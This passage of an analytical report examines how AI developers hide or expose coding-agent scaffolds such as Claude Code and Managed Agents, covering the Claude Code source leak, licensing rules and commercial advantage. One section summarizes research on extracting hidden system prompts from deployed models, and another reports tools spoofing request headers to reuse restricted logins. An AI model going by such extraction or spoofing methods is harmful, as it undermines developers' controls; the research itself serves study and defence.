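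Developers can keep the scaffold hidden in four ways, which they can combine. They can give customers a closed program to install, issue a login that works only with that program, run the scaffold as an online service, or return the agent's reasoning and history in a form that customers can't read.

### A closed program on the customer's machine

Claude Code usually works this way. The customer installs the program and types a request, and the program runs the loop on the customer's computer, where it can open files and run commands. Only the model runs elsewhere. In the leap-year repair, the program would read dates.py from the customer's disk and send its contents to the model along with the instructions and tool definitions. The model would reply with the next tool call, which the program would carry out locally.

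This arrangement costs the developer little to run, because customers supply the computers. But a determined customer can read the program's prompts, because the program has to send their text to the model from the customer's own machine. Compiling the program makes its source code hard to read, and encryption protects each request from strangers on the network, but neither stops the machine's owner from reading a request before it leaves. Companies can also send Claude Code's requests through a gateway, a relay server that they often run themselves. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* mentions this as a possible setup.

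Logic that never appears in a request, such as the rule for when to shorten a long history, is easier to hide. A patient observer could still guess at that rule by comparing the requests before and after the history is shortened.

Customers who pay by the token can also estimate the length of a hidden prompt from their bill, because they are charged for every token in it. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions came to 16,600 tokens per step. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, those tokens cost about 6.6 cents per step with Opus 5.5, or a third of a cent once Anthropic's servers have stored the text for reuse.

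A developer can hide more by having its servers add part of the prompt. Anthropic already does this on a small scale. When a request to Opus 5.5 includes any tool, the API adds its own system prompt of 286 tokens. If the customer's program declares Anthropic's ready-made shell tool, the definition adds another 325 tokens, and the standard set of browser tools brings the total to about 6,600. The program sends only a short declaration, and Anthropic's servers supply the text that the model reads. A developer could supply a whole scaffold's instructions this way, so that the local program sent only the request and file contents. The instructions would then not appear in the traffic, although a customer might still get the model to repeat them.

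Anthropic also uses contracts to control how companies distribute its scaffold. A company that offers Claude Code inside its own product must not modify the program, and each end user must log in with their own credentials. But Anthropic released its Agent SDK, a software kit, so that other developers could build agents on the machinery that runs Claude Code, according to the company's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026).

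### A login that works only with the developer's program

Anthropic sells access to its models by the token, through API keys, and by monthly subscription. When a subscriber logs in through a program, that program receives an OAuth token, a temporary credential that it attaches to each request. Anthropic's server can then refuse requests that carry this credential but come from any other program.

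By late 2025, several outside coding tools, including OpenCode and Cline, were using these subscription credentials. According to *Escape Velocity*, an article about OpenCode, the tools sent request headers that Anthropic's servers treated as coming from Claude Code. On 9 January 2026, Anthropic added server checks that rejected the credentials when other tools used them, with the error message that they were "only authorized for use with Claude Code". On 19 February, it added a section on credentials to its terms.

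Those dates come from the article, but Anthropic's own terms confirm the rule. Subscription logins are only for ordinary use of Claude Code and Anthropic's other applications, and developers of outside products must use API keys. They may not offer a Claude login in their own applications or send their users' requests through subscription credentials. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these rules without notice.

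Later announcements make the boundary less clear. Anthropic's *Agent SDK 概览*, part of its Chinese documentation, says that from 15 June, subscribers' use of the Agent SDK, and of a command that runs Claude Code from a script, would draw on a separate monthly credit. Anthropic paused the change on that date. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that both uses, along with "third-party app usage", still counted against subscription limits. This seems to conflict with a ban on subscription logins in third-party apps. The phrase may refer to the use of apps that start the official program on a subscriber's behalf, because the terms allow a subscriber to log in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code that another company hosts.

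In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Subscribers use these credits with an API key, so they can presumably spend them in OpenCode. OpenAI had already taken the opposite approach to Anthropic's January block by explicitly allowing ChatGPT subscribers to log in through OpenCode, and it extended the permission to OpenHands, RooCode and Pi.

A restricted login doesn't hide any part of a scaffold. The program still sends the same prompts, and the customer can inspect them as easily as before. Anthropic's block also didn't keep outside scaffolds away from its models, since anyone could still connect one with an API key and pay by the token. To make access product-only, Anthropic would also have to stop selling API keys.

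Even then, the developer would have to keep improving its checks. A server can identify a program only by what it sends, and the owner of the machine can study an official copy and imitate it. Stricter checks make this harder but also risk locking out legitimate customers. The developer may also lose some goodwill, as Anthropic did in January.

### A scaffold that the developer runs as a service

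A server-side scaffold hides much more, because customers never receive the program. Anthropic has sold one since April 2026 as Claude Managed Agents. According to the *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the customer chooses a model, writes a system prompt, selects tools and sends a task. Anthropic runs the loop and, by default, provides the sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent runs commands and edits files. The customer receives the agent's messages and results as a stream of events.

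Customers can retrieve the full event history, and Anthropic's console lets them open any step and read the raw data. But this history can differ from what the model read. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that stores every event in a log outside the scaffold and lets the scaffold rearrange or shorten the events before passing them to the model. In the notation used earlier for the loop, the customer can retrieve the history $h_t$, while the procedure $C$ that turns it into the model's input stays with Anthropic. A log that included the complete input to each model call would reveal much of $C$, so a developer who wants to keep $C$ secret would have to leave that input out.

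The developer can also update the scaffold without any work from customers. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so they made the scaffold clear the context and start afresh. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets only added overhead. With a server-side scaffold, Anthropic can remove such a feature for every customer at once. But Anthropic warns that behaviour may change between releases, and customers who can't see the code may not know why an agent has started to act differently.

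Running the service takes more engineering than distributing a program. Anthropic first put the scaffold, the sandbox and the record of each session in one container, a self-contained software environment. If a container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also struggled to diagnose faults, because the containers they needed to open often held customers' data. Anthropic then separated the three parts, so that a new copy of the scaffold can read the session record and continue where a failed one stopped. The scaffold also no longer has to wait for a sandbox before it calls the model, which cut the typical delay before the first output by roughly 60%.

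Anyone can use Anthropic's scaffold for $0.08 per hour of active running time, plus the usual price of tokens. In Anthropic's pricing example, a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58. The hourly charge is about 14% of that.

It is uncertain how much better the agent works as a result. Anthropic reported that Managed Agents succeeded up to 10 percentage points more often than a standard prompting loop in an internal test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows* (2026). The test covered only one kind of task, producing structured files, and the 10-point gain was the best case.

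Hosted tools apply the same idea to a single part of a scaffold. The customer writes the main loop but leaves a job such as web search to the developer. With Anthropic's search tool, one request can set off several rounds of searching on Anthropic's servers before the customer gets a reply. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, plus tokens. OpenAI also sells hosted tools, and in 2025 it began offering its deep research agent through an API. The customer sends a question, and the agent searches and reads on OpenAI's servers, then returns a report with citations. This arrangement suits research on public sources much better than fixing code on the customer's own disk.

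### Bringing a hosted scaffold to local files

Anthropic's original design combined the scaffold and the sandbox, so customers whose code was on a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the scaffold themselves. Running it themselves would have given them access to the hidden program. Once the two were separate, Anthropic could keep the scaffold and let customers run the sandbox.

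Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes the procedure. The customer runs a small program called a worker, which collects jobs from a queue at Anthropic. Claude and its scaffold run on Anthropic's side and send each tool call to the worker, which carries it out locally and returns the result. For the leap-year repair, the worker would run the tests on the customer's computer and report the failure. Anthropic's scaffold would then determine how the failure is presented to the model and send back a request to read dates.py. The customer could inspect the two requests and the worker's code, but not the process that produced the requests.

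Whenever the agent reads a customer's file, the contents go to Anthropic as a tool result, although Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that files and repositories don't leave the customer's environment. Anthropic also keeps the record of each session until the customer deletes it, so the service doesn't qualify for zero data retention, an agreement under which Anthropic doesn't store a customer's data. Nor does it qualify for the contract that US health organisations need under the privacy law HIPAA. Some customers with sensitive local files therefore can't use it.

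The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* noted that Anthropic still kept the agent's control loop on its own servers in May 2026. On 12 November, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta that lets some customers run the whole service, including the scaffold. Until then, teams that wanted agents with access to critical systems to run entirely in their own environment had to build such a platform themselves.

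The model still runs outside the customer's network, but customers can send the scaffold's requests through their own gateway and record every prompt it composes. Even if Anthropic distributes only compiled code, the self-hosted version is about as exposed as any other closed program on a customer's machine. Anthropic seems to have valued these customers more than the extra secrecy.

Anthropic also receives less information about what self-hosting customers do. *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) reports that when a customer calls Claude through Anthropic's own API, each request carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment. The customer can't switch these off, but the self-hosted server doesn't send them if the customer uses another provider, such as Amazon Bedrock. Vonk relied on the documentation and hadn't run the beta. In return, customers now have to patch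 and configure the service, as Help Net Security noted in its report on the beta.

### Reasoning and history the customer can't read

A developer can also let customers build their own scaffolds while hiding part of the state that passes through them. In OpenAI's Responses API, the customer's program sends a new message or tool result with the identifier of the previous response. OpenAI's servers restore the model's earlier reasoning before the model continues. The customer receives the visible answer, any tool calls and a new identifier, but not the reasoning. OpenAI also offers compaction as a setting in the same API, so customers don't have to design their own method of shortening long conversations.

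For customers who don't want OpenAI to store their data, the company can return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's program saves and includes in the next request. Either way, the customer can reuse the reasoning in later requests but can't read it.

This works well with local files, because the customer's own scaffold runs the loop and the tools. The developer has to provide some storage and computing, and customers benefit from features that the developer uses in its own products. OpenAI reported that retained reasoning and compaction together almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The developer keeps the content of the reasoning and the compacted history hidden, but the customer writes the rest of the scaffold.

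Customers can inspect their own messages, the tool calls and the number of tokens they pay for. If an agent keeps acting on a mistaken conclusion from twenty steps ago, they can't find and delete it. They can only contradict it in a new message or go back to an earlier point. They also can't transfer the state to another company's model. A complete log of visible events is a sensible precaution, since compaction can discard something the agent later needs, which can be recovered only if someone has stored it.

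### Hiding the code and denying its use

A customer of Managed Agents can't copy Anthropic's scaffold but still benefits from everything it adds to the model. To withhold that benefit too, a developer has to keep the scaffold for its own staff or sell it only to selected customers. Hiding the code therefore lets a developer sell the scaffold to everyone without letting them copy it, but does little to prevent misuse.

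The table ranks the arrangements from 1 (best) to 5. The secrecy ranking reflects how much of the developer's scaffold stays hidden, so opaque state ranks below a server-side scaffold even though customers can't read the state. The ranking for local work assumes the customer wants an agent to use private files and tools with little engineering. The server-side scaffold appears twice because its usefulness depends heavily on where the sandbox is.

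| Arrangement | Secrecy | Usefulness for local work | Does the customer get to use the developer's scaffold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side scaffold, developer's sandbox | 1 (tied) | 5 | Yes |
| Server-side scaffold, customer's sandbox | 1 (tied) | 3 | Yes |
| Opaque state in the customer's own scaffold | 3 | 4 | Only its memory features |
| Closed program on the customer's machine | 4 | 1 | Yes |
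| Login restricted to the closed program | 5 (adds no secrecy) | 2 (same program, less choice) | Yes |

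## How hidden scaffolds leak or get rebuilt

A private scaffold can stop being exclusive if its code leaks, the developer publishes it, or outsiders build one that works just as well. Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a closed program, but its source code has leaked twice.

### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic releases Claude Code as compact code that computers can run but people struggle to read. In version 2.1.88, which it published on npm, a public software registry, Anthropic accidentally included a source map, a file that links the compact code back to the original so that engineers can trace faults. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March 2026 and posted the discovery on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The file pointed to an archive of the original code on Anthropic's own cloud storage,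 according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that the archive contained more than 512,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files.

The leak contained almost everything a competitor would want to know about the scaffold. Outsiders had already worked out parts of Claude Code, but Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, writes that this was the first time they could see clearly how it assembles the model's context. This procedure, $C$ in the earlier notation, is normally the hardest part to observe. The code also contained dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had built but not released. One let Claude review its last session and carry lessons into later ones, and another kept an assistant working in the background while the user was idle. The leak didn't include the model's weights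 or, according to Anthropic, any sensitive customer data.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), a researcher at the security company LayerX said that someone seemed to have bypassed the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. Anthropic withdrew the version from npm, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

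Anthropic then asked GitHub, the site that hosted most of the copies, to remove them under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, many of which contained no leaked code. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes one developer who lost his copy of Anthropic's public repository, where he had edited only a short instruction file. Anthropic said it hadn't intended this and within hours narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies of it.

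By then Sigrid Jin, a South Korean developer, had used OpenAI's Codex to rebuild the core of Claude Code in Python overnight and had published the result as Claw Code. About 100,000 people bookmarked it within a day. It was still available at the end of April, and a July survey of coding scaffolds listed it as an active project.

A similar but smaller leak had happened a year earlier, in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its source. Someone turned the extracted code into a tool called OpenAGI. According to OpenAGI's own description, quoted in the Anthropic takedown notice that GitHub (2025) published, its maker had removed the login so that anyone with an ordinary Anthropic API key could use all the features. GitHub removed 15 repositories.

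### What rivals gained from the leak

Several commentators predicted that competitors would benefit. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of what competitors did next. It examines the source code of eleven scaffolds, including the leaked version of Claude Code. The researchers examined the code of eight of these scaffolds in April and again in July.

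They saw a good deal of copying over those three months. Codex adopted the exact names of Claude Code's hooks, the points where a user's own commands run automatically, and gained a tool that imports a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands began reading Claude Code's plugin format and adopted Claude Code's way of dividing the prompt into fixed and changing parts so that the fixed part is cheaper to resend.

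Most of these changes didn't require the leak. Hooks and plugins belong to a public system that Anthropic invites other people to build on, as *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) describes. The importer reads files that Claude Code saves on the user's disk. The division of the prompt is more likely to have come from the leak, although someone who inspected Claude Code's requests could probably have found it too. Barbaste and colleagues don't trace any of these changes to the leak. They also didn't run the scaffolds on a common set of tasks, so their study can't show whether any rival performed better afterwards.

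Rivals probably gained little accuracy from the leaked code. In Liu and Han's tests, other developers' models did no better in Claude Code than in the free mini-SWE-agent, so a competitor that copied all of Claude Code would probably not have repaired more software with it. The leaked code also aged quickly. By July, Anthropic had moved from version 2.1.88 to 2.1.206, and Barbaste and colleagues warn that the current program may differ from the one they read. The plans for unreleased features were probably worth more to a competitor than the existing code, because they showed what Anthropic thought worth building next.

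### What OpenAI publishes of Codex

OpenAI has published Codex's code since April 2025. By September 2026, its public repository had about 11,000 recorded changes (Zaninotto, 2026, *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*). The July release that Barbaste and colleagues studied has about 1.1 million lines. It includes the loop, the patch format for editing files, the rules for approving commands, the sandbox, and a system that carries notes between sessions. Competitors can read how all of these work without a leak.

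However, the repository doesn't contain the whole scaffold. OpenAI's servers supply Codex with settings for each model, including its prompt and how it should use tools, so OpenAI can change how Codex works with a new model without releasing new code. A user can presumably read these settings once they reach the program, but someone who copies only the public code won't have them. OpenAI also withholds the weights, the training data and the ability to read the model's retained reasoning.

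A developer cannot easily withdraw a scaffold it has published. Google developed its Gemini CLI scaffold as open source, and Alibaba built Qwen Code from a copy of it. In 2026 Google announced a closed successor called Antigravity CLI. Google can keep later improvements private, but the last open version stays available under a licence that lets others modify and distribute it.

### Recovering hidden prompts

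If a scaffold runs on a server, outsiders can't read the prompt in the program's requests, so they would have to extract it from the model's outputs. Several research teams have tested how often extraction works.

*Just Ask* (2026) reports success with all 41 models it tested, recovering elements such as the model's stated identity, principles and constraints. But the paper scores success largely by how closely repeated or separate attempts agree. Agreement is weaker evidence than a comparison with the true text, because a model might consistently describe rules it learned in training or invent the same plausible prompt each time. The paper also gives a score for agreement between different approaches for only 32 of the 41 models.

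*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) tested extraction on prompts at five levels of complexity, with the most complex taken from real commercial services. All five of its accuracy measures fell gradually as the prompts became longer and more structured. They also fell when only part of the model's output was visible. Server-side agents tend to have long prompts and hide some of the model's output, so they should be harder targets than a simple chatbot, but a developer still shouldn't rely on a prompt staying secret.

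A recovered prompt may also be less useful than it seems. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who used an automated search to improve a scaffold and then tested each group of changes separately. Changes to long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, changes to tools by 3.3, and changes to the code that runs between steps by 2.2. The new system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3. These results come from one search and may not hold for other scaffolds, but they suggest that someone who has only the prompt lacks most of what makes a scaffold work.

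### Building an equivalent

Competitors who would rather build their own scaffold can learn from many open-source ones. Zaninotto examined 246 open-source repositories of coding scaffolds and related tools. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the designs of 13 open scaffolds in detail, but leaves out Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't published its source.

Useful features also spread fast. Between April and July, the number of scaffolds in Barbaste and colleagues' study that load tool descriptions only when needed rose from one to three, as did the number that can restore files to an earlier point in a task. Some programmers credit the source directly, as in a scaffold called Hermes, where code comments name OpenCode and Codex as the origin of particular parts. A competitor can discover a feature by using the product and then write its own version, though none of this proves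 that the two versions perform equally well.

Automated search may make rebuilding a scaffold easier still. Lin and colleagues started a search from a scaffold that offered only shell commands, and the finished scaffold scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It also worked with models from four families. The search didn't need access to private code, though the score isn't remarkable, since mini-SWE-agent's developers report more than 74% with a different model. On ARC-AGI-3, outside teams came close to a perfect score on the public games without OpenAI's memory features.

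Whether outsiders can match a scaffold depends partly on how much of it they can see. The table compares a closed program that runs on the customer's machine with a scaffold that runs on the developer's servers.

| What outsiders want to know | Closed program | Server-side scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tool definitions | Visible in requests, unless servers add them | Hidden, though partly recoverable |
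| Tool calls and their results | Visible | Usually visible in the event history |
| How the scaffold shortens history | Can be inferred by comparing requests | Hidden if the developer doesn't log the model's input |
| Contents of opaque state | Hidden | Hidden |
| Training tasks and rewards | Hidden | Hidden |

The last row matters much more to some competitors than to others. A company that builds its own tool around Claude doesn't need Anthropic's training data, because Claude has already learned from it. The company only needs to discover the conventions Claude learned, such as a preferred format for edits, and it can test different formats through the API. OpenCode, for example, already gives GPT models a patch format and most other models a tool that replaces one piece of text with another. A rival developer with its own model could copy Claude Code's conventions exactly, but its model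 wouldn't have been trained to use them, so the developer would need to pay for that training.

Neither kind of competitor can easily keep pace with the developer's own updates. Barbaste and colleagues point out that only the developer can adjust a server-side scaffold on the day it releases a new model. Everyone else can start testing only after the release. And if the developer keeps a scaffold for its own staff only, outsiders can't compare their outputs with the scaffold's and may not know what performance to aim for.

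### Legal protection

Contracts, trade-secret law and copyright each protect a scaffold against different people. A contract can forbid customers from modifying or reverse-engineering the program, but it binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads a leaked copy from GitHub may never have accepted Anthropic's terms.

US trade-secret law covers information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It doesn't stop a competitor from inventing the same thing independently or working out how a lawfully acquired product operates. This protection suits a server-side scaffold well because customers never receive the code. After a leak, the owner may still have a claim against someone who knew the code had leaked by mistake, but the claim gets harder to sustain once tens of thousands of people have copies.

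Anthropic relied on copyright in responding to both leaks. Copyright protects the code as written but not the methods it carries out, so a competitor can study how a program shortens its history and write different code to do the same thing. Anthropic may also have trouble showing that it owns copyright in all of Claude Code, because the program reportedly wrote about 90% of its own code and US law protects only human authorship. *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026) says Anthropic may still have a valid claim, but with significant caveats. Much would depend on how far Anthropic's engineers determined what the code looked like.

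The legal status of Claw Code is even less certain. Freire describes it as a translation of the entire program, which would favour Anthropic, since translating a protected work normally requires permission. Others describe it as a fresh rewrite of the core design. Its creators say independent audits found none of Anthropic's code in it. Software companies have traditionally defended such rewrites by separating the engineers who study the original from those who write the replacement. Jenkins doubts this defence works when an AI system does both jobs, and thinks Claw Code is probably a derivative work. She finds no clear answer on whether US fair use might allow it, as it allowed Google to reuse parts of Oracle's Java interface. Anthropic's position on the rewrite was legally untested when she wrote on 30 April.

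Anthropic's position is somewhat awkward because of its defence in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over the company's use of their books to train its models. Anthropic argued that this was fair use, and the judge largely agreed for the books the company had bought. In *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, Ball (2026) notes that companies often defend one copyright case while bringing another, and sees no hypocrisy in that alone.

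Takedown notices are much faster than lawsuits because no judge has to approve them first. In 2025, GitHub received 2,661 DMCA notices, which affected 47,288 repositories. Takedown notices can make direct copies harder to find, as Anthropic's did, but they can't undo what readers have already learned.

### Whether a stolen scaffold is useful without its model

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the harm from a stolen scaffold depends on how closely the developer has fitted it to one model. If the fit is close, a thief needs both the scaffold and the model's weights to get full performance, so stealing only one does less damage. If the scaffold works well with any model, a single theft could improve many models with little adaptation.

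The additive model from earlier makes the argument more precise. Suppose a thief replaces its present scaffold $s_0$ with a stolen scaffold $s$ and runs its own model $m'$ in it. The gain is

$$\text{score}(m',s)-\text{score}(m',s_0) = (\beta_s-\beta_{s_0}) + (\gamma_{m's}-\gamma_{m's_0})$$

The first bracket is the scaffold's average advantage across models. The second is the difference in how well the two scaffolds suit the thief's model. If the stolen scaffold is good only because its developer trained another model in it, the first bracket is small and the second may well be negative.

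Gundlach and colleagues' own data contain both patterns. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, one specialised scaffold made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run than a general-purpose one did. On GAIA, a similar change helped some models and hurt others. As far as is known, nobody had trained the models in these particular scaffolds, so the results show that a scaffold can suit some models better than others but don't test the effect of training a model to fit one. Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which small models did much worse after a change of tools, is better evidence that training can fit a model to its scaffold.

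Fitting a scaffold closely to one model protects it less when that model is on sale, because someone who steals only the scaffold can buy API access to the model and use the two together. OpenAGI's users did this in 2025 with their own API keys. Close fitting helps mainly when the thief can't get access to the model, for example because the developer hasn't released it or has banned the thief from using it.

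Withholding a scaffold also does little to stop someone who steals the model's weights. The thief can try public scaffolds and train the model further in any of them. Kim and colleagues briefly retrained a small model, which undid much of its mismatch with a new scaffold. Retraining a leading model would cost far more, but probably much less than developing one.

A thief also doesn't have to use the whole scaffold. An engineer could discard the parts that suit only Claude and keep a better way of searching files or recovering from errors. Fitting a scaffold closely to one model therefore reduces the value of running a stolen copy unchanged much more than the value of reading it.

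Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers could make a scaffold depend on tools or services available only inside the company or to approved organisations. A stolen copy would then fail at every step that needed one of them. This seems more reliable than relying on a close fit, because the developer can refuse requests from strangers. A capable thief could still write replacements, which would be easy for a simple search tool but hard for a tool that relied on a private database or another unreleased model.

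They also suggest that securing scaffolds may matter as much as securing the models. For software repair, the claim looks exaggerated, because free scaffolds already score within a few points of the developers' own. The claim is more plausible for an internal scaffold that greatly improves many models on a dangerous task, but outsiders cannot tell whether one exists.

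## Whether a private scaffold is a lasting commercial advantage

Even a scaffold that stays secret may earn its developer little, because it may be only slightly better than free ones or useful only until the next model comes out. Whether it gives a lasting advantage depends on how much better or cheaper it makes the developer's product, and on how long competitors are unable to offer the same improvement.

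### Duration in months

Duration ends when rivals match the scaffold or when newer models no longer need it, whichever comes first. If rivals take $T_r$ months to match it, and a model that does as well without it arrives after $T_m$ months, the advantage lasts

$$D = \min(T_r,\ T_m)$$

Suppose Company A releases a scaffold that raises its model's success rate from 60% to 66%. Rivals would match it in 3 months if Company A published the code and in 10 months if it kept the code secret. These numbers are invented.

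| Invented example (months) | Rivals match it after | New model doesn't need it after | Advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code published, slow model progress | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Code secret, slow model progress | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Code published, fast model progress | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Code secret, fast model progress | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Secrecy delays rivals by seven months, but it lengthens Company A's advantage by only three months if models improve slowly and not at all if they improve quickly. If each month of the lead brings in $2 million of extra profit, the three extra months are worth $6 million. Company A would have to subtract the cost of secrecy from that amount, including lost sales to customers who want to inspect the code.

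Company A could also stay ahead by replacing the scaffold every few months, so that anyone who copied the current version would benefit only briefly. Its advantage would then come from the engineers who build the next version and their early access to the next model, rather than from any one scaffold.

### Improving the model and scaffold together

Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to concentrate the AI industry in fewer companies. One reason they give is that a developer can improve its model and scaffold together. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude, whose internals only Anthropic can examine. Outsiders might then struggle to match the pair, because training a large general-purpose model from scratch for their own scaffold is prohibitively expensive.

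A developer could also use its control of training against companies that build on its models. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to Apple's ability to favour its own applications in its App Store. Anthropic could train Claude to work best in the outside scaffolds it wants to succeed, and other scaffolds might then perform worse with each new model.

They also expect scaffolds to become more expensive as companies use computing power to improve the designs and combine several models in one system. Finally, they think scaffolds may help expensive models more than cheap ones, which would increase the return on large investments in computing.

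Gundlach and colleagues call all this speculation. Their data don't show that scaffolds help expensive models more, or that Anthropic already benefits from improving its models and scaffolds together. Evidence on the first point is mixed, since Starace found that the choice of scaffold mattered most for the smallest Anthropic model he tested. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that good scaffolds, if they are cheap to build, could instead let cheap models compete with expensive ones.

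Outsiders also don't have to train a model from scratch. Cursor, a programming tool with its own scaffold, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Cursor presumably adapted Kimi K2.5 to its own tools for a small fraction of what training a new model would have cost.

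Most makers of scaffolds can't afford the training this route requires. Cursor could, since it was worth about $60 billion when SpaceX bought it in August 2026. Cursor also needed another company to publish a strong model. It has since told two US congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, and the committees' report found no American open model with the price and performance customers want. If American companies stop using Chinese models, the concentration argument becomes considerably stronger.

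Anthropic advertises its hosted scaffold as "tuned for performance" and promises that customers can launch an agent in days instead of months. The time saved is probably the better selling point, since native scaffolds led free ones by at most a few points in most software repair tests. But saving customers time doesn't depend on secrecy, because they would still pay someone to run and maintain the service if the code were public.

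### Shared standards and open scaffolds

Shared standards make it easier for customers to change scaffolds. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, is a public standard for connecting tools to agents. A company that uses MCP to connect an agent to its sales database can reuse the connection in any scaffold that supports MCP. Anthropic built Managed Agents to accept any tool offered through MCP. Parts of Claude Code, such as its plugin format, have become informal standards too.

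These standards cover the connections between a scaffold and other software, but not how the scaffold selects and shortens the text that the model reads. Customers may also write procedures that work in only one scaffold. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) compares this risk to companies' dependence on Oracle's databases. The basic query language, SQL, was a public standard, but many companies wrote their business rules in Oracle's own extension of it. To leave Oracle, they would have had to rewrite decades of code.

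A chart from Messer, an entrepreneur who also promotes his own businesses in the article, shows that the share of enterprises using three or more families of AI models rose from 68% to 81%. This suggests that most large customers have so far avoided committing to one supplier. But the chart covers only models, and a company could use several models and still depend on one scaffold.

Open scaffolds offer some of what a private one would otherwise offer exclusively. OpenCode, an open scaffold, lets programmers switch between companies' models without changing tools. The software is free, and an optional subscription to hosted models costs $10 a month, according to Amplifying, a site that tracks coding tools.

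OpenCode also has features that can make it better than a native scaffold for some work. *Escape Velocity* describes a test by the software company LogRocket in which OpenCode and Claude Code used the same model to reorganise code whose parts depended on one another. Claude Code made two errors because it worked through the dependencies in the wrong order. OpenCode gave the model live compiler reports, which guided it through the dependencies correctly. This is one small test, but a programmer who often does such work might reasonably choose OpenCode even if Claude Code performs slightly better on average.

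The performance gap between two scaffolds can be much larger than the usual gap between native and free ones. Zaninotto cites a test in which the same model solved between 68% and 88% of 25 tasks, depending on which of eight scaffolds it used. That difference is only five tasks, and the result was published by a company that sells tools for agents. Even if the result is accurate, a private scaffold gives its developer an exclusive advantage only if it beats the best free alternative, not just the worst.

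### Features that newer models don't need

Anthropic's engineers write that scaffolds contain assumptions about what Claude can't do alone, and that these assumptions "can go stale as models improve". In their example, Sonnet 4.5 needed context resets, but Opus 4.5, released about two months later in late 2025, didn't. A rival that spent three months copying the resets would have finished after Anthropic stopped needing them.

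Larger design choices can become outdated as well. Anthropic first gave each agent a single computing environment because earlier models couldn't manage several at once. Later models could, and the single environment became a limitation. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes scaffold design as partly a matter of choosing what to remove as models improve.

Some parts of a scaffold should last longer because they don't compensate for a weakness in the model. Even a much better model needs a computer to run programs on and permission to open a customer's files. Anthropic also moved customers' login credentials out of the environment where Claude's code runs, a protection that doesn't depend on how capable the model is. Leaving the credentials there and limiting what each one allowed would have relied on Claude being unable to do much with limited access.

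Anthropic expects its scaffolds to keep changing, so it designed Managed Agents around interfaces that should outlast them. Customers' programs use these interfaces to start a session or retrieve its history, and Anthropic can replace the scaffold without changing them. Customers may stay because rewriting their programs for another service would be expensive. The interfaces have to be public for customers to use them, so any lasting advantage they provide doesn't depend on secrecy.

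Gundlach and colleagues consider whether future models will build whatever tools they need, making elaborate scaffolds unnecessary. They think it more likely that scaffolds will stay important or become more so. Both views can be right if developers keep needing scaffolds but replace most of what is in them. A secret scaffolding technique would then lose value quickly, and the developer's early access to its next model would matter more.

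### OpenCode after the credential block

Claude Code's lead in users was shrinking quickly even before the March 2026 leak. Codex had 5% as many users as Claude Code in September 2025 and 40% as many in January 2026, according to *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, an analysis by the private-company research firm Sacra. Most of Codex's code was public throughout this period. Better models or ChatGPT's large customer base may explain much of Codex's growth, but keeping Claude Code's source private didn't stop its lead from shrinking.

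OpenCode offers a better test of what controlling access can do, because on 9 January 2026 Anthropic stopped Claude subscribers from using their logins in it. Most figures for OpenCode's growth come from OpenCode itself and appear in *Escape Velocity*, an article on the site BestHub and AI Engineer's company directory. Amplifying warns against treating OpenCode's claims about its reach as data on paying users, and separately counts npm downloads.

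| Date | OpenCode's reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About November 2025 | 650,000 monthly users | *Escape Velocity* |
| May 2026 | 6.5 million monthly developers | BestHub |
| June 2026 | 7.5 million monthly users | *Escape Velocity* |
| August 2026 | More than 16 million monthly developers | AI Engineer |
| 18–24 September 2026 | 2.2 million npm downloads | Amplifying |
| Four weeks to 8 November 2026 | 3.7 million npm downloads a week | Amplifying |

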